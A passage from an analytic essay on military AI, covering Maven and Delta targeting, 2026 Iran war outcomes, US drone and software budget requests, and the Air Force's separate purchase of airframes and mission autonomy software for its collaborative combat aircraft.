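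An accurate detection can also lead to a bad strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Syrians said the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died and a third lost an arm, although the US military rejected the survivor's claim. The computer vision had correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside.

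Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased. The increase doesn't show that Maven was responsible, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret.

### Delta: one picture for drones and guns

Compared with Maven, Ukraine's Delta is used less to find targets and more to share their locations. For example, a drone crew marks a Russian howitzer on the digital map, and an artillery commander with a gun in range sees the mark and takes on the target. The gunners calculate their aim with the fire-control program Kropyva, while the drone stays overhead so that its crew can report where the shells land. Without a shared map, the crew would have to pass the coordinates by radio or telephone up one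 chain of command and down another, and the howitzer might move before anyone fired.

A small reconnaissance drone can see the howitzer but cannot destroy it, so a gun has to fire at a target it cannot see. By connecting the drone and the gun, Delta raises the combat value of both without changing either. This gain does not depend on onboard guidance, so it is separate from the gain from terminal guidance. It would remain even if all the drones were replaced, as long as the new ones could send video to the same map.

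The United States also gave Ukraine this kind of information, using Maven to help locate Russian equipment. Manson told Hendrix that the system "still wasn't good enough" at that stage, but that its performance helped supporters inside the Pentagon argue for it.

Delta's usefulness has also depended on ammunition supplies. In the winter of 2023–24, while American aid was stalled in Congress, Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells and pass up targets they could see on their screens. Better information sharing still helped them choose where to use the shells they had, but it could not much increase the total number of targets hit, since each gun was already firing every shell it received.

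### Targets struck are an output

A count of targets struck measures how much work a force did. It does not measure whether the strikes destroyed their targets, whether those losses weakened the enemy, or whether the weakened enemy gave in. It also gives the strike on the school in Minab the same weight as a strike on a missile factory.

In Iran, these measures diverged widely. Output was very high, and the immediate effect was also large if CENTCOM is right that launches fell by more than 90 percent. But by 21 July Iran had attacked more than 30 commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Reuters' *US military says it has ended its latest strikes on Iran* (2026), and in late August there was no way out of the war in sight, according to AP's *After six months of war in Iran, is the US achieving its goals?* (2026). Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale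 of the strikes without bringing strategic success, and cites Vietnam, where the number of attack sorties, in the hundreds of thousands, was a notoriously bad measure of progress. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Defenders of the software reply that a strategy can fail even when the software works. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. In the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), Caine said that in 38 days the force had achieved the president's three objectives, which were to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and the defence industry that could rebuild its power to strike abroad. Iran's attacks since then make his claim about the missiles and drones hard to accept, and his claim about the defence industry also looks doubtful. CENTCOM's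 count of more than 155 damaged or destroyed vessels better supports his claim about the navy.

The reply is fair to Maven. It was built to find and assign targets, and a program for that purpose could not have shown the president whether bombing would reopen a strait. A government's poor choice of war does not make the software useless. But the reply also weakens the claim that software is now the decisive factor in war, because it implies that fast targeting can work as intended and still leave a war undecided. The weaker claim, that software is very valuable, still holds because it lets a much smaller staff do the work of a large one, whatever the strategy.

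The Pentagon could test the software itself by replaying a week of old sensor recordings to two teams of equal size, one using Maven and the other using the earlier tools. Referees who knew what had been at each location could count the correct targets each team prepared per hour, and the schools and farm vehicles it wrongly approved as targets. Repeating the exercise with a limited number of weapons would show whether Maven's users chose better targets or only more of them.

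To judge a campaign, commanders need measures tied to its purpose. The July strikes were meant to protect shipping, so the number of ships passing safely through the strait each day would have been a better measure than the number of sites bombed. For the defence of American bases, better measures would be the number of launchers destroyed before they fired and the number of interceptors saved as a result.

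Ukraine's drone units earn points for hits they can prove on video and exchange the points for new equipment. Strikes that miss earn no points, and the government can change the number of points for each type of target as its priorities shift. But the system still rewards hits rather than their effect on the battle, so a crew has reason to chase whatever earns the most points that month, even if a target worth fewer points is holding up the infantry nearby.

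## Whether defence budgets under-invest in software

The war with Iran left the United States short of missiles and strengthened an older complaint about how the Pentagon divides its money. In *America Can't Win Tomorrow's Wars with Yesterday's Defense Budget*, Hoff, the policy director of the Ronald Reagan Institute in Washington, calls American defence spending "misaligned with modern warfare". Hoff notes that nearly every system American forces used in the war dates from the Reagan administration or earlier, and that the only weapon less than 15 years old was the LUCAS attack drone.

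The use of old weapons is weak evidence that defence budgets under-invest in software. Maven and Claude helped choose targets for aircraft designed decades ago, and a bomber from the 1980s can run software written last month. Hoff dates each weapon by its original design, which misses the later software upgrades that advocates of software recommend.

Bondar and Mande think the United States should worry more about the software that connects drones than about buying the drones. CFR blames a purchasing system that dates from a time when the country was so far ahead that overspending was a greater risk than falling behind. Whether defence budgets under-invest in software depends on how much money already goes to it and whether more would help.

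### The American requests for 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026, the year that began in October 2025, was the first to give autonomy a section of its own. It came to $13.4 billion out of nearly $1 trillion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Aircraft took $9.4 billion, surface vessels $1.7 billion, underwater craft $734 million and ground vehicles $210 million. Another $1.2 billion was for "enabling capabilities", which a senior official described as the autonomy software that lets all these systems work together. That is 9 percent of the total. (The parts add up to slightly less than $13.4 billion, probably because of rounding.)

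The administration requested more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Of that, $54.6 billion was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that absorbed Replicator. This was about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG received in fiscal 2026.

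Oliverio (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of this money, also called Drone Dominance, in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

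Collaborative autonomy, which helps uncrewed systems work together, is the closest match to the previous year's line for enabling software, though probably not an exact one. Its share of the total is about the same as before, but its funding would nearly quadruple, from $1.2 billion to $4.5 billion. Measured against only the uncrewed systems, without counter-drone weapons, supply and staff, its share rises to 21 percent. Both sides of the debate over whether the Pentagon neglects software could accurately cite this request.

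European figures are no clearer. In 2025 the British government promised to spend at least 10 percent of its defence equipment budget on "novel technologies" such as drones and AI, and more than £1 billion on a network to connect sensors with weapons. It could meet the 10 percent target by buying only airframes. China announces a total defence budget each year but no figure for software.

### What Congress did with the $54.6 billion

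Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the base budget, the part that Congress renews every year. The administration wanted the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial official, said that reconciliation money gives the department more freedom over when to spend it and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

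The Pentagon had already relied on reconciliation money, on a smaller scale, in its fiscal 2026 request. Defense One's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* reports that the Air Force's drone wingmen were to get $789.4 million for prototypes with reconciliation but only $111 million without it. Congress passed that year's reconciliation bill but was much less willing to pass another. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that Susan Collins, a Republican senator, called the fiscal 2027 plan a "terrible risk".

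In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $1 billion for DAWG (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). By August three of the four defence committees had drafted bills, none of which replaced the reconciliation money. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) lists DAWG first among the programmes that stood to lose. By then Republicans were working on a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the whole Pentagon instead of the $350 billion it had requested. They intended most of the $60 billion for the costs of the Iran war, especially new munitions.

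The Pentagon had said in June that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones, according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. On 14 October Hegseth made a new appeal for about $50 billion in reconciliation money, so that the Pentagon could eventually buy millions of drones. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion. But the $53.6 billion was also to come from reconciliation, so the two sums are probably mostly the same money, and adding them would count it twice.

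Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up funds for Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command also depend on a reconciliation bill that may not pass. According to Forecast International, the bill's chances fell further in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Reconciliation helps only a party that can win votes in both chambers, and Republicans will lose that ability when the new Congress meets in January.

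Senate appropriators have offered DAWG a smaller but steadier sum. Their draft bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, adds $3 billion for DAWG to the base budget and spreads its drone money across the armed services. If this comes on top of the $1 billion the administration requested in the base budget, DAWG would get about 7 percent of what it wanted, but almost 18 times what it had the year before.

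The Senate Appropriations Committee objects to one-time money in general. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed the law. It also argues that companies will not invest in production or research without a signal that orders will continue.

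This objection is especially strong for software. A government can buy a million drones once and store them, at least until they become outdated, but recognition models need constant retraining. A single payment of $4.5 billion might produce good first versions and then leave nobody to update them. Hurst is also right that a budget drafted a year or more in advance suits this work badly. A programme would do best with steady funding that it could redirect quickly, and neither the administration's plan nor the Senate's quite provides that.

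### Where software spending hides

Even a fully funded budget would not show how much the Pentagon spends on software. The 9 percent figure for fiscal 2026 covers programs that work across many platforms, but the code that flies a particular drone is usually included in that drone's price. The Navy requested $376.4 million for its Triton reconnaissance drone, mostly for upgrades, and that total does not separate software from hardware such as antennas.

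Some software spending is also recorded as salaries or maintenance. When a sergeant writes a program for a drone unit, the cost appears under military pay, and when a contractor fixes an error in old code, it may appear under maintenance. Like most analysts, the Congressional Research Service leaves personnel and operations out of its tables of weapons spending, so the comparison omits this work.

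Some of the cost of developing software never reaches the defence budget. Venture capitalists put $56 billion into defence technology companies in 2025, by Hoff's count. If a company spends its investors' money on autonomy software and then sells the Pentagon a complete drone for a fixed price, the budget records the purchase of a drone, although a large part of what the Pentagon paid for may be code.

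It is also hard to find every relevant budget line. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, reports the results of a search of budget documents for terms such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The $13.4 billion is spread across 348 lines, an average of under $40 million each. The results depend on the words officials use. Since September 2026, federal documents have called AI "Super Intelligence", so a search for only one of these names would miss some of the money.

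Broad categories have the opposite fault, because they include hardware. DefenseScoop reports that the fiscal 2027 request has $58.5 billion for AI and for networks meant to connect the services' command centres. That is 4 percent of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request, but the networks need radios and computers as well as software. If only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy counts, the share is 0.3 percent. The choice of definition therefore changes the share by a factor of 13, enough to determine whether it looks too small.

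The House committee's bill could make the accounts clearer. To promote competition, it requires a modular open systems approach, which means published interfaces between a weapon's parts. When a buyer can obtain the software and the airframe from different firms, each needs its own price, and analysts could then add up the prices.

### What the Reagan Institute's figure counts

Hoff's main statistic is that less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract spending goes to top defence technology companies, even though the Pentagon's spending on defence technology has doubled in recent years. The figure is based on which companies receive contracts, and both new and old suppliers sell a mix of software and hardware, so it does not measure spending on software.

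If Anduril is one of the companies counted, spending on the wings and batteries of its drones raises Hoff's percentage. Lockheed Martin, an older contractor, writes much of the code in the F-35, but the percentage leaves that code out. If the Pentagon moved a $2 billion order for identical airframes from Lockheed to Anduril, the percentage would rise even though spending on software had not changed.

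The denominator is also a problem, because contract spending includes fuel, food, building repairs and health care, which nobody expects a drone company to supply. Hoff writes that the remaining 99 percent goes to a small number of large, established contractors. That does not follow, because some of it goes to builders, caterers and thousands of other small firms.

Hoff's best example, LUCAS, is also a piece of hardware. It went from concept to use in 18 months and costs around $35,000, while a traditional missile can cost millions. It is a good argument for buying from new companies and for buying cheap weapons, but it shows very little about how much the Pentagon should spend on software. Hoff, who wants old and new suppliers to work together, mostly uses it to argue for such purchases.

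### What the last dollar buys

A defence budget under-invests in software if the last dollar spent on software adds more to military results than the last dollar spent on hardware. A low software share would not prove this, even if analysts could measure it perfectly, because a small share can be enough, just as salt is a tiny part of a restaurant's costs but doubling the amount would ruin the food.

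A hypothetical army is considering a $100 million software program that costs nothing to install on its $500 drones. The army could have 50,000 drones or a million.

| | 50,000 drones | 1,000,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on drones | $25 million | $500 million |
| Program's share of all spending | 80% | 17% |
| Extra drones the $100 million could buy instead | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Increase in fleet if it did | Fivefold | One fifth more |
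| Success rate the program must reach, if it is now 15% | 75% | 18% |

The program and its price are the same in both columns, but in this example the case for buying it is stronger for the larger army, which would spend a smaller share of its budget on software. The smaller army should buy the program only if it multiplies the success rate by more than five, because without it the army could buy five times as many drones. For the larger army, an improvement of a little over a fifth is enough. A program that doubled the success rate would therefore be a bad purchase for the smaller army, where software would take 80 percent of spending, and an excellent one for the larger army, where it would take 17 percent.

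The general rule is short. Let H be spending on airframes and s the success rate, as before. An extra sum ΔF does more good in software than in airframes when the proportional rise in the success rate is larger than the proportional rise in airframes that the same money would buy:

Δs/s > ΔF/H

For the fiscal 2026 request, H is very roughly the $12.2 billion that did not go to enabling software. Another $122 million would have bought about 1 percent more uncrewed systems. If spending that sum on software would have made the existing systems more than 1 percent more effective, the Pentagon was spending too little on software, and if less, too much. The true threshold may be a little different because the $12.2 billion also contains research and some code. A critic would need an estimate of software's effect to show that 9 percent for software is too low, but nobody has published one.

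The rule is easier to apply to cheap attack drones. The Army said in December 2025 that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. A $100 million software program for all of them would have to raise their success rate by a tenth to justify its cost. If every drone also needed a $100 module to run the software, the modules would add $34 million and the required gain would rise to about 13 percent. The reported gains from terminal guidance in Ukraine are many times larger, though some of the American drones may already have terminal guidance.

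The rule counts only one year's hardware spending, which sets the threshold too high, because an update can also improve drones that the army bought in earlier years. But the threshold should also rise to reflect that the number of pilots limits how many drones can fly, and that a program that goes out of date in six months has to earn back its cost in that time.

Hegseth's plan to buy millions of drones would lower software's share of the budget while strengthening the case for software. That share alone would make the Pentagon appear to be getting worse.

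### Funding rules made for hardware

The best evidence for under-investment concerns spending rules. Congress gives the Pentagon separate funds for research, procurement and operations. The Pentagon generally has two years to commit research money, three for procurement and one for operations. This scheme suits a tank, which engineers develop, a factory builds and mechanics then keep running.

Software fits badly into budget categories because it is never finished. When the enemy repaints its trucks and a team retrains the recognition model, the work could count as research, since it produces something new, or as maintenance, since it keeps an old function working. If officials classify it as research and the programme has only operations money left, the team may have to wait for the next budget or ask permission to move funds. A rule that delays a tank programme by a few weeks could take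 up most of the time a drone programme has before the enemy's next countermeasure.

Since fiscal 2021 Congress has let selected software programmes pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single account. These pilot programmes remain small. Defense One put their potential funding for fiscal 2026 at $1.07 billion, about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's $179 billion research request. That was more than 20 percent above 2024, but $233 million of it depended on reconciliation. The 0.6 percent figure understates total software spending because most military software is outside the pilots and is funded under the ordinary rules.

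The ordinary budget rules allow some flexibility. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs resources for the Joint Staff, explained that DAWG uses research money because it develops new capabilities in weeks and does not settle on one design. Research money can also buy finished items, though not usually a large batch of identical ones. DAWG can therefore use the same fund to pay for software and a few hundred drones to run it on. An ordinary infantry division that wants to update drones it already owns has less flexibility.

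Late budgets make the problem worse. According to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, the Pentagon began 21 of the past 27 fiscal years in a government shutdown or under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that carries forward the previous year's funding. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or increase production rates unless Congress makes an exception. These restrictions also affect factories, but a ten-week delay is a small part of a shipbuilding schedule and most of a 12-week adaptation cycle in Ukraine.

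In fiscal 2026 the Army asked for more freedom to move money among its drone, counter-drone and electronic warfare programmes. Congress merged more than a dozen of the Army's budget lines but refused to grant all the flexibility the Army wanted, and appropriators said they "discourage" similar requests, according to Defense Daily.

Congress has reason to be careful, because about 70 percent of the $350 billion reconciliation request was for accounts that the defence secretary's office manages, and the public documents explain little about how it would spend the money. CSIS notes that this gives the office flexibility but makes it harder for Congress to supervise. Members cannot tell when a software project is failing if they don't know what the fund is for.

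### Late software, unused software

Software delays have held up finished hardware. For a year from July 2023, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35 fighters because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. Lockheed Martin kept building the aircraft and parked them. When deliveries resumed, the jets had interim software that was good enough for training but not for combat. During that year, finishing the software would have released the parked jets, while building more would only have added to them.

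More money might not have produced the code any sooner. The computers also had problems, and testing takes time. Software engineers have known since the 1970s that adding programmers to a late project often makes it later, because the people who understand it have to stop and teach the newcomers. Working software can therefore be scarce even when the software budget is generous.

The new ground-control system for GPS satellites, known as OCX, is the clearest warning that spending more on software may not produce the planned system. Work under the main contract began in 2010, and government auditors repeatedly traced delays to problems with software and cybersecurity. The Space Force used an early version to launch satellites and check them in orbit, but the full system never took over the constellation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Space Force cancelled the contract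 in April 2026. By then the project had cost billions of dollars, all of which would have counted towards a higher software share of the defence budget.

Advocates of software can reply that the Pentagon bought OCX as if it were a ship, with one large contract, requirements fixed at the start and the main delivery at the end. That is a reasonable criticism, but it shifts the complaint from how much the Pentagon spends to how it buys. The remedy would be better purchasing and more government engineers who can judge a supplier's code, which would cost far less than the sums in dispute. Extra billions spent under the old methods might produce another OCX. The Pentagon was also slow to commit its 2025 reconciliation money, which suggests that cash was not its tightest limit.

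After the Iran war, there was a strong case for spending more on some hardware. The reconciliation request included $10.9 billion for Patriot interceptors and $10.5 billion for THAAD, and the Senate's draft bill includes $47.2 billion for additional munitions. Making the Maven targeting software faster would have added little, since it was already identifying targets faster than forces were striking them.

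The same Senate bill adds $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s, or about $164 million each, and $500 million to continue Block 4, the package of new software, sensors and weapons that the upgraded computers are meant to support. For about the price of three extra jets, the upgrade would eventually improve hundreds. But the committee also adds $334 million for changes to the engine and cooling system that the new electronics will need, so a large part of what looks like an investment in software is spending on hardware.

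In air defence, software may be the better buy even while interceptors are scarce. The committee adds $170 million for air and missile defence software and provides $32 billion for interceptors. Because the software costs about half of one percent as much as the interceptors, it would pay for itself if it let the same defences work with half of one percent fewer missiles, for instance by stopping two batteries from firing at a target that one could handle. That seems an easy standard to meet, and the Army could check it by replaying recorded attacks with and without the software and counting the missiles fired.

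## Who earns the money: buying software and airframes separately

How much a company earns from air-defence software depends on its bargaining position as well as on how useful the software is, so it may not get a share of the money its software saves on missiles. If software now drives the value of drones, and buyers pay suppliers for what they contribute, a firm should be able to sell autonomy software separately and earn more than the firm that builds the airframe. The US Air Force has set up something close to a test of this.

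### Two competitions for one aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that will fly beside crewed fighters and take general directions from their pilots. The Air Force wants to eventually have about 1,000 of them, in several types. The first type, Increment 1, is meant to fight other aircraft and have a combat radius of 700 nautical miles (1,300 kilometres), according to *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026).

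On 17 June 2026 the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts for Increment 1 to two companies. General Atomics, which made the Predator and the Reaper, will build the FQ-42A, and Anduril will build the FQ-44A. Together they are to deliver at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. A second competition, for the software that will direct the aircraft in combat, is still running. The Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this arrangement "software sold separately".

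Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the Air Force chose the airframes based on cost, schedule and performance, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). All five original bidders could compete again, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but the two that had already built prototypes, Anduril and General Atomics, won. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) reports that both had also invested in full-rate production before the award.

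Those grounds fit the view that production comes first, since readiness to manufacture counted for a lot. But they don't show that the Air Force considers software less important, because it deliberately left the combat software out of this decision. It also cited schedule and affordability when it chose which software firms to fund.

The Air Force keeps the exact price secret. Helfrich said only that the programme was meeting or beating its target of one third of the cost of an F-35. Mehta and Marrow take $82.5 million as the price of a recent F-35A. A third of that is $27.5 million, which explains the common figure of less than about $30 million. At $27.5 million each, 150 aircraft would cost about $4.1 billion. This total presumably excludes the combat software, for which no licence price is public.

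*Air Force Goes Split Buy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, points out that running two types of aircraft for the same job adds significant costs. Helfrich answered that continuous competition improves schedule and cost, and often performance. How many aircraft each firm builds will depend partly on how fast it can deliver them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

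### How the software comes apart from the aircraft

A CCA runs two layers of software. Flight autonomy handles take-off, level flight, navigation between set points, and landing. The airframe maker supplies it, because an error there can destroy the aircraft. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out a task that a human pilot has assigned, such as intercepting another aircraft. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* calls it "essentially the pilot in the seat".

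The two layers connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of standards that the government owns. Like the published list of commands described earlier, it lets the mission software send commands for manoeuvres, which the flight software carries out. Every software supplier must continue to comply with the standards. One aim is to break "vendor lock", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026). Vendor lock, or lock-in, means that a buyer cannot leave a supplier without great expense.

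In February 2026 one of Anduril's prototypes flew a set of tests using Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI. It then switched in mid-air to Anduril's own software, Lattice, repeated the tests and landed. The same month, General Atomics' prototype flew with Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the defence contractor RTX. By November Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and used tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

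Mulchandani and Shanahan recommended this kind of separation in 2022, and these flights are good evidence that it works on real jets. The Air Force goes further and claims that suppliers can easily move one program between different makers' aircraft. That is harder than swapping two programs on the same aircraft, because the airframes may turn, accelerate and sense differently.

The separation also covers only part of the software. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed soon after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed in May. That autopilot is presumably part of the flight layer, so the airframe's price already includes software that the aircraft cannot fly safely without. General Atomics would earn money from software even if its mission software never won a contract.

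### How many software firms remain

Reports differ on how many firms are still competing to supply the mission software because each counts a different stage or group, as the Air Force's own announcement shows. The summary line of *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) counts "six other companies", while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* refers to three other firms. *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024) gives an older figure of five.

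| Stage | Number of firms | Which firms |
|---|---|---|
| Development pool, July 2024 | 5 | An earlier group |
| Six-year contract pool, June 2026 | 6 | Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Shield AI |
| Funded to compete from June 2026 | 3 | Anduril, Collins Aerospace, Shield AI |
| Funded for a second six months | 1 or 2 | Not announced by early December 2026 |
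| Main supplier for Increment 1, by summer 2027 | 1 | To be chosen |

The word "other" is misleading in both reports. General Atomics and Anduril, which are already building the airframes, are among the six firms in the pool, and Anduril is also one of the three with funding. That leaves only four firms in the pool, two of them funded, that are not already building the airframes.

The first six months end in mid-December 2026, and by early December the Air Force had not announced another software award. Shield AI (2026) announced its production contract on 17 June, and reports of a Shield AI award in July refer to the same contract.

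A firm that loses in 2027 stays in the pool, and the Air Force can order licences from any of the six firms throughout the six-year contract. It plans a large fly-off after three years to decide whether to keep the 2027 winner.

None of the three funded firms sells only software. Anduril and Shield AI both build aircraft, and Collins makes aviation electronics. Four of the six firms in the pool are established defence contractors. The Air Force has shown that it can buy mission software as a separate product, but it has not yet shown that a company can survive by selling only software.

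### Why valuable software can earn little

A supplier can't charge the full worth of its product if the buyer has a good alternative. Suppose the best mission program adds v₁ dollars of value to each aircraft, the second-best adds v₂, and the second firm would accept a price of c. The most the better firm can charge is

c + (v₁ − v₂)

If the best program is worth $10 million per aircraft to the Air Force, and a rival program worth $9 million would sell for $1 million, the winner can charge at most $2 million. The Air Force keeps the other $8 million of value. If the rival went out of business, the price could rise towards $10 million without any change in the program.

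A program's value in combat depends on what it does, but the amount its seller can earn depends on how much better it is than the next-best alternative and what that alternative costs. This is why guidance modules in Ukraine sell for much less than they may be worth to the army.

The CCA contract strengthens the buyer's position further. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets its needs, judged by operators' feedback and performance in combat. It can also turn to five other software suppliers. The airframe makers are better protected, because the Air Force does not plan to let other companies compete for later batches of Increment 1. Each faces one rival until Increment 2. Up to six designs for that increment could reach the prototype stage next year, according to Defense One's *Up to six designs could move ahead* (2026).

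Fewer rivals do not guarantee more profit, though, because software costs so little to copy. If an airframe maker keeps 10 percent of a $27.5 million price, it earns $2.75 million. A software firm that keeps half of its licence fee would earn the same from a $5.5 million fee, a fifth of the airframe's price. The software firm could therefore make more profit than the airframe maker on far less revenue. Whether it does depends on fees and margins that neither side has published.

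Too much competition can also hurt the buyer. If a program costs $300 million to develop, the firm needs $2 million per aircraft to recover that cost when 150 aircraft use it, or $300,000 when 1,000 do. If rivals push the price below this level, some of them will leave, and the remaining firms can charge more. An open architecture protects a buyer only while at least two firms have a working program to connect to it, which is a good reason for the Air Force to pay three firms to keep developing theirs.

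Anduril's experience shows that a firm left out of one stage of software prototyping can win funding later. Prus gives the company's account in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. The Air Force left Anduril out of the next stage in mid-2025. Anduril then put more of its own money into rebuilding the program, for which it had hired more engineers and former fighter pilots. The new version first flew in February 2026 and won Anduril a place among the three funded firms in June.

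A closed contract would probably have shut Anduril out for years. But investors valued the company at about $30 billion, and it had its own jet to test the software on. A small firm that sells only software would find it much harder to go a year without a contract, let alone wait for the fly-off.

### Software firms that build aircraft

Helsing began as a specialist in military AI but has since opened factories. It would have had little reason to do so if selling software alone were the best business in defence. In July 2026 it raised $1.8 billion from ten investors at a valuation of $18 billion, according to *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

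Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* describes a change of strategy at Helsing from AI specialist to arms manufacturer, with private money paying for weapons before any government has ordered them. The company's flagship is now the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet 11 metres long with a maximum take-off weight of four tons. Helsing says the jet's design suits high-volume production. It also makes the HX-2, an attack drone with a range of 100 kilometres, and a small uncrewed submarine. In 2025 it bought the German aircraft maker Grob, and it said its first drone factory, in southern Germany, had an initial capacity of more than 1,000 HX-2s a month.

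Helsing still makes software. Its Centaur program flew a fighter jet over the Baltic Sea in 2025, with a human-piloted aircraft acting as the opponent. Helsing says it can fit Centaur to another aircraft within months. A second program, Altra, combines data from drones and other sensors into a picture of the battlefield.

Anduril has sold hardware and software together since its early years, when its products included surveillance towers that ran on its Lattice software. It has since added drones, jets and rocket motors. The company is privately owned and does not publish how its revenue divides between hardware and software. Any such split would depend on its accounting, since revenue from a tower sold with Lattice could count as either.

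Software companies may be moving into hardware because customers buy finished weapons. Defence ministries can test a drone, store it and issue it to a brigade, but many lack the engineers to combine one firm's software with another firm's airframe. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance budget request also included far more money for buying uncrewed systems than for the software that connects them, so a company that sells only software is competing for the smaller sum.

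Good integration may also require control of both the software and the airframe. A firm with its own aircraft can fly whenever it likes, keep all the data, and move a camera or add a faster chip if the software needs it. Terhorst acknowledged that closed systems have this advantage. The CCA competition could provide evidence. If owning the airframe matters a great deal, Lattice should clearly outperform Hivemind on Anduril's jet but not on General Atomics' jet.

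The third explanation is that the profit comes from selling hardware in volume. Suppose a firm sells 10,000 drones at $20,000 each and keeps 15 percent as profit. It earns $30 million. If it sold only a $1,000 software licence for each drone and kept 80 percent, it would earn $8 million. Selling the whole drone is more profitable despite the much lower margin, provided that customers keep ordering drones.

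All three explanations fit what Helsing has done. Its funding does not help to choose between them, because its $18 billion valuation reflects what investors expect the whole company to earn and does not separate those earnings by product.

### Cheap drones and permanent licences

Panter offers a fourth explanation. He starts by arguing that a company makes money from a cheap product only if customers use it up and keep replacing it, and that weapons are used up on that scale only in a major war. In peacetime the military fills its warehouses and stops ordering. Makers of expensive weapons keep their factories open by exporting, but allies can build cheap drones themselves.

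Large numbers of cheap weapons also need software to coordinate them. Several of the new companies make software that could do this, including Anduril with Lattice, Shield AI with Hivemind and Helsing with Altra. Panter suspects that they may sell the hardware for little or no profit until their software becomes indispensable, then charge for licences and updates indefinitely. Printer makers similarly sell cheap printers and expensive ink. If he is right, a drone's low price is a poor guide to what it will cost over ten years.

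He suggests this only as a possibility and offers no company accounts to support it. The argument also applies poorly to the CCA. The aircraft is not cheap, at nearly $30 million, and the Air Force chooses its mission software. It could put Shield AI's program on every jet Anduril builds, so Anduril cannot use the airframe to sell its own software licences.

This is the main reply to Panter: an open architecture lets the buyer keep the drone and replace the program. How far it protects the buyer depends on the cost of switching. If changing suppliers costs the Air Force k dollars per aircraft, the current supplier can charge up to

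c + (v₁ − v₂) + k

In the earlier example, a switching cost of $3 million would raise the highest possible price from $2 million to $5 million. A-GRA reduces k because the new supplier does not have to rewrite its program for each aircraft. But the Air Force would still have to test the new program, and pilots would have to learn how it behaves. Anduril says that good technical performance is not enough because pilots must trust and understand their robotic wingmen, and it has built planning and debriefing tools to help them do so. A squadron that has used one program for three years may be reluctant to switch to another, even one that is slightly better and costs less.

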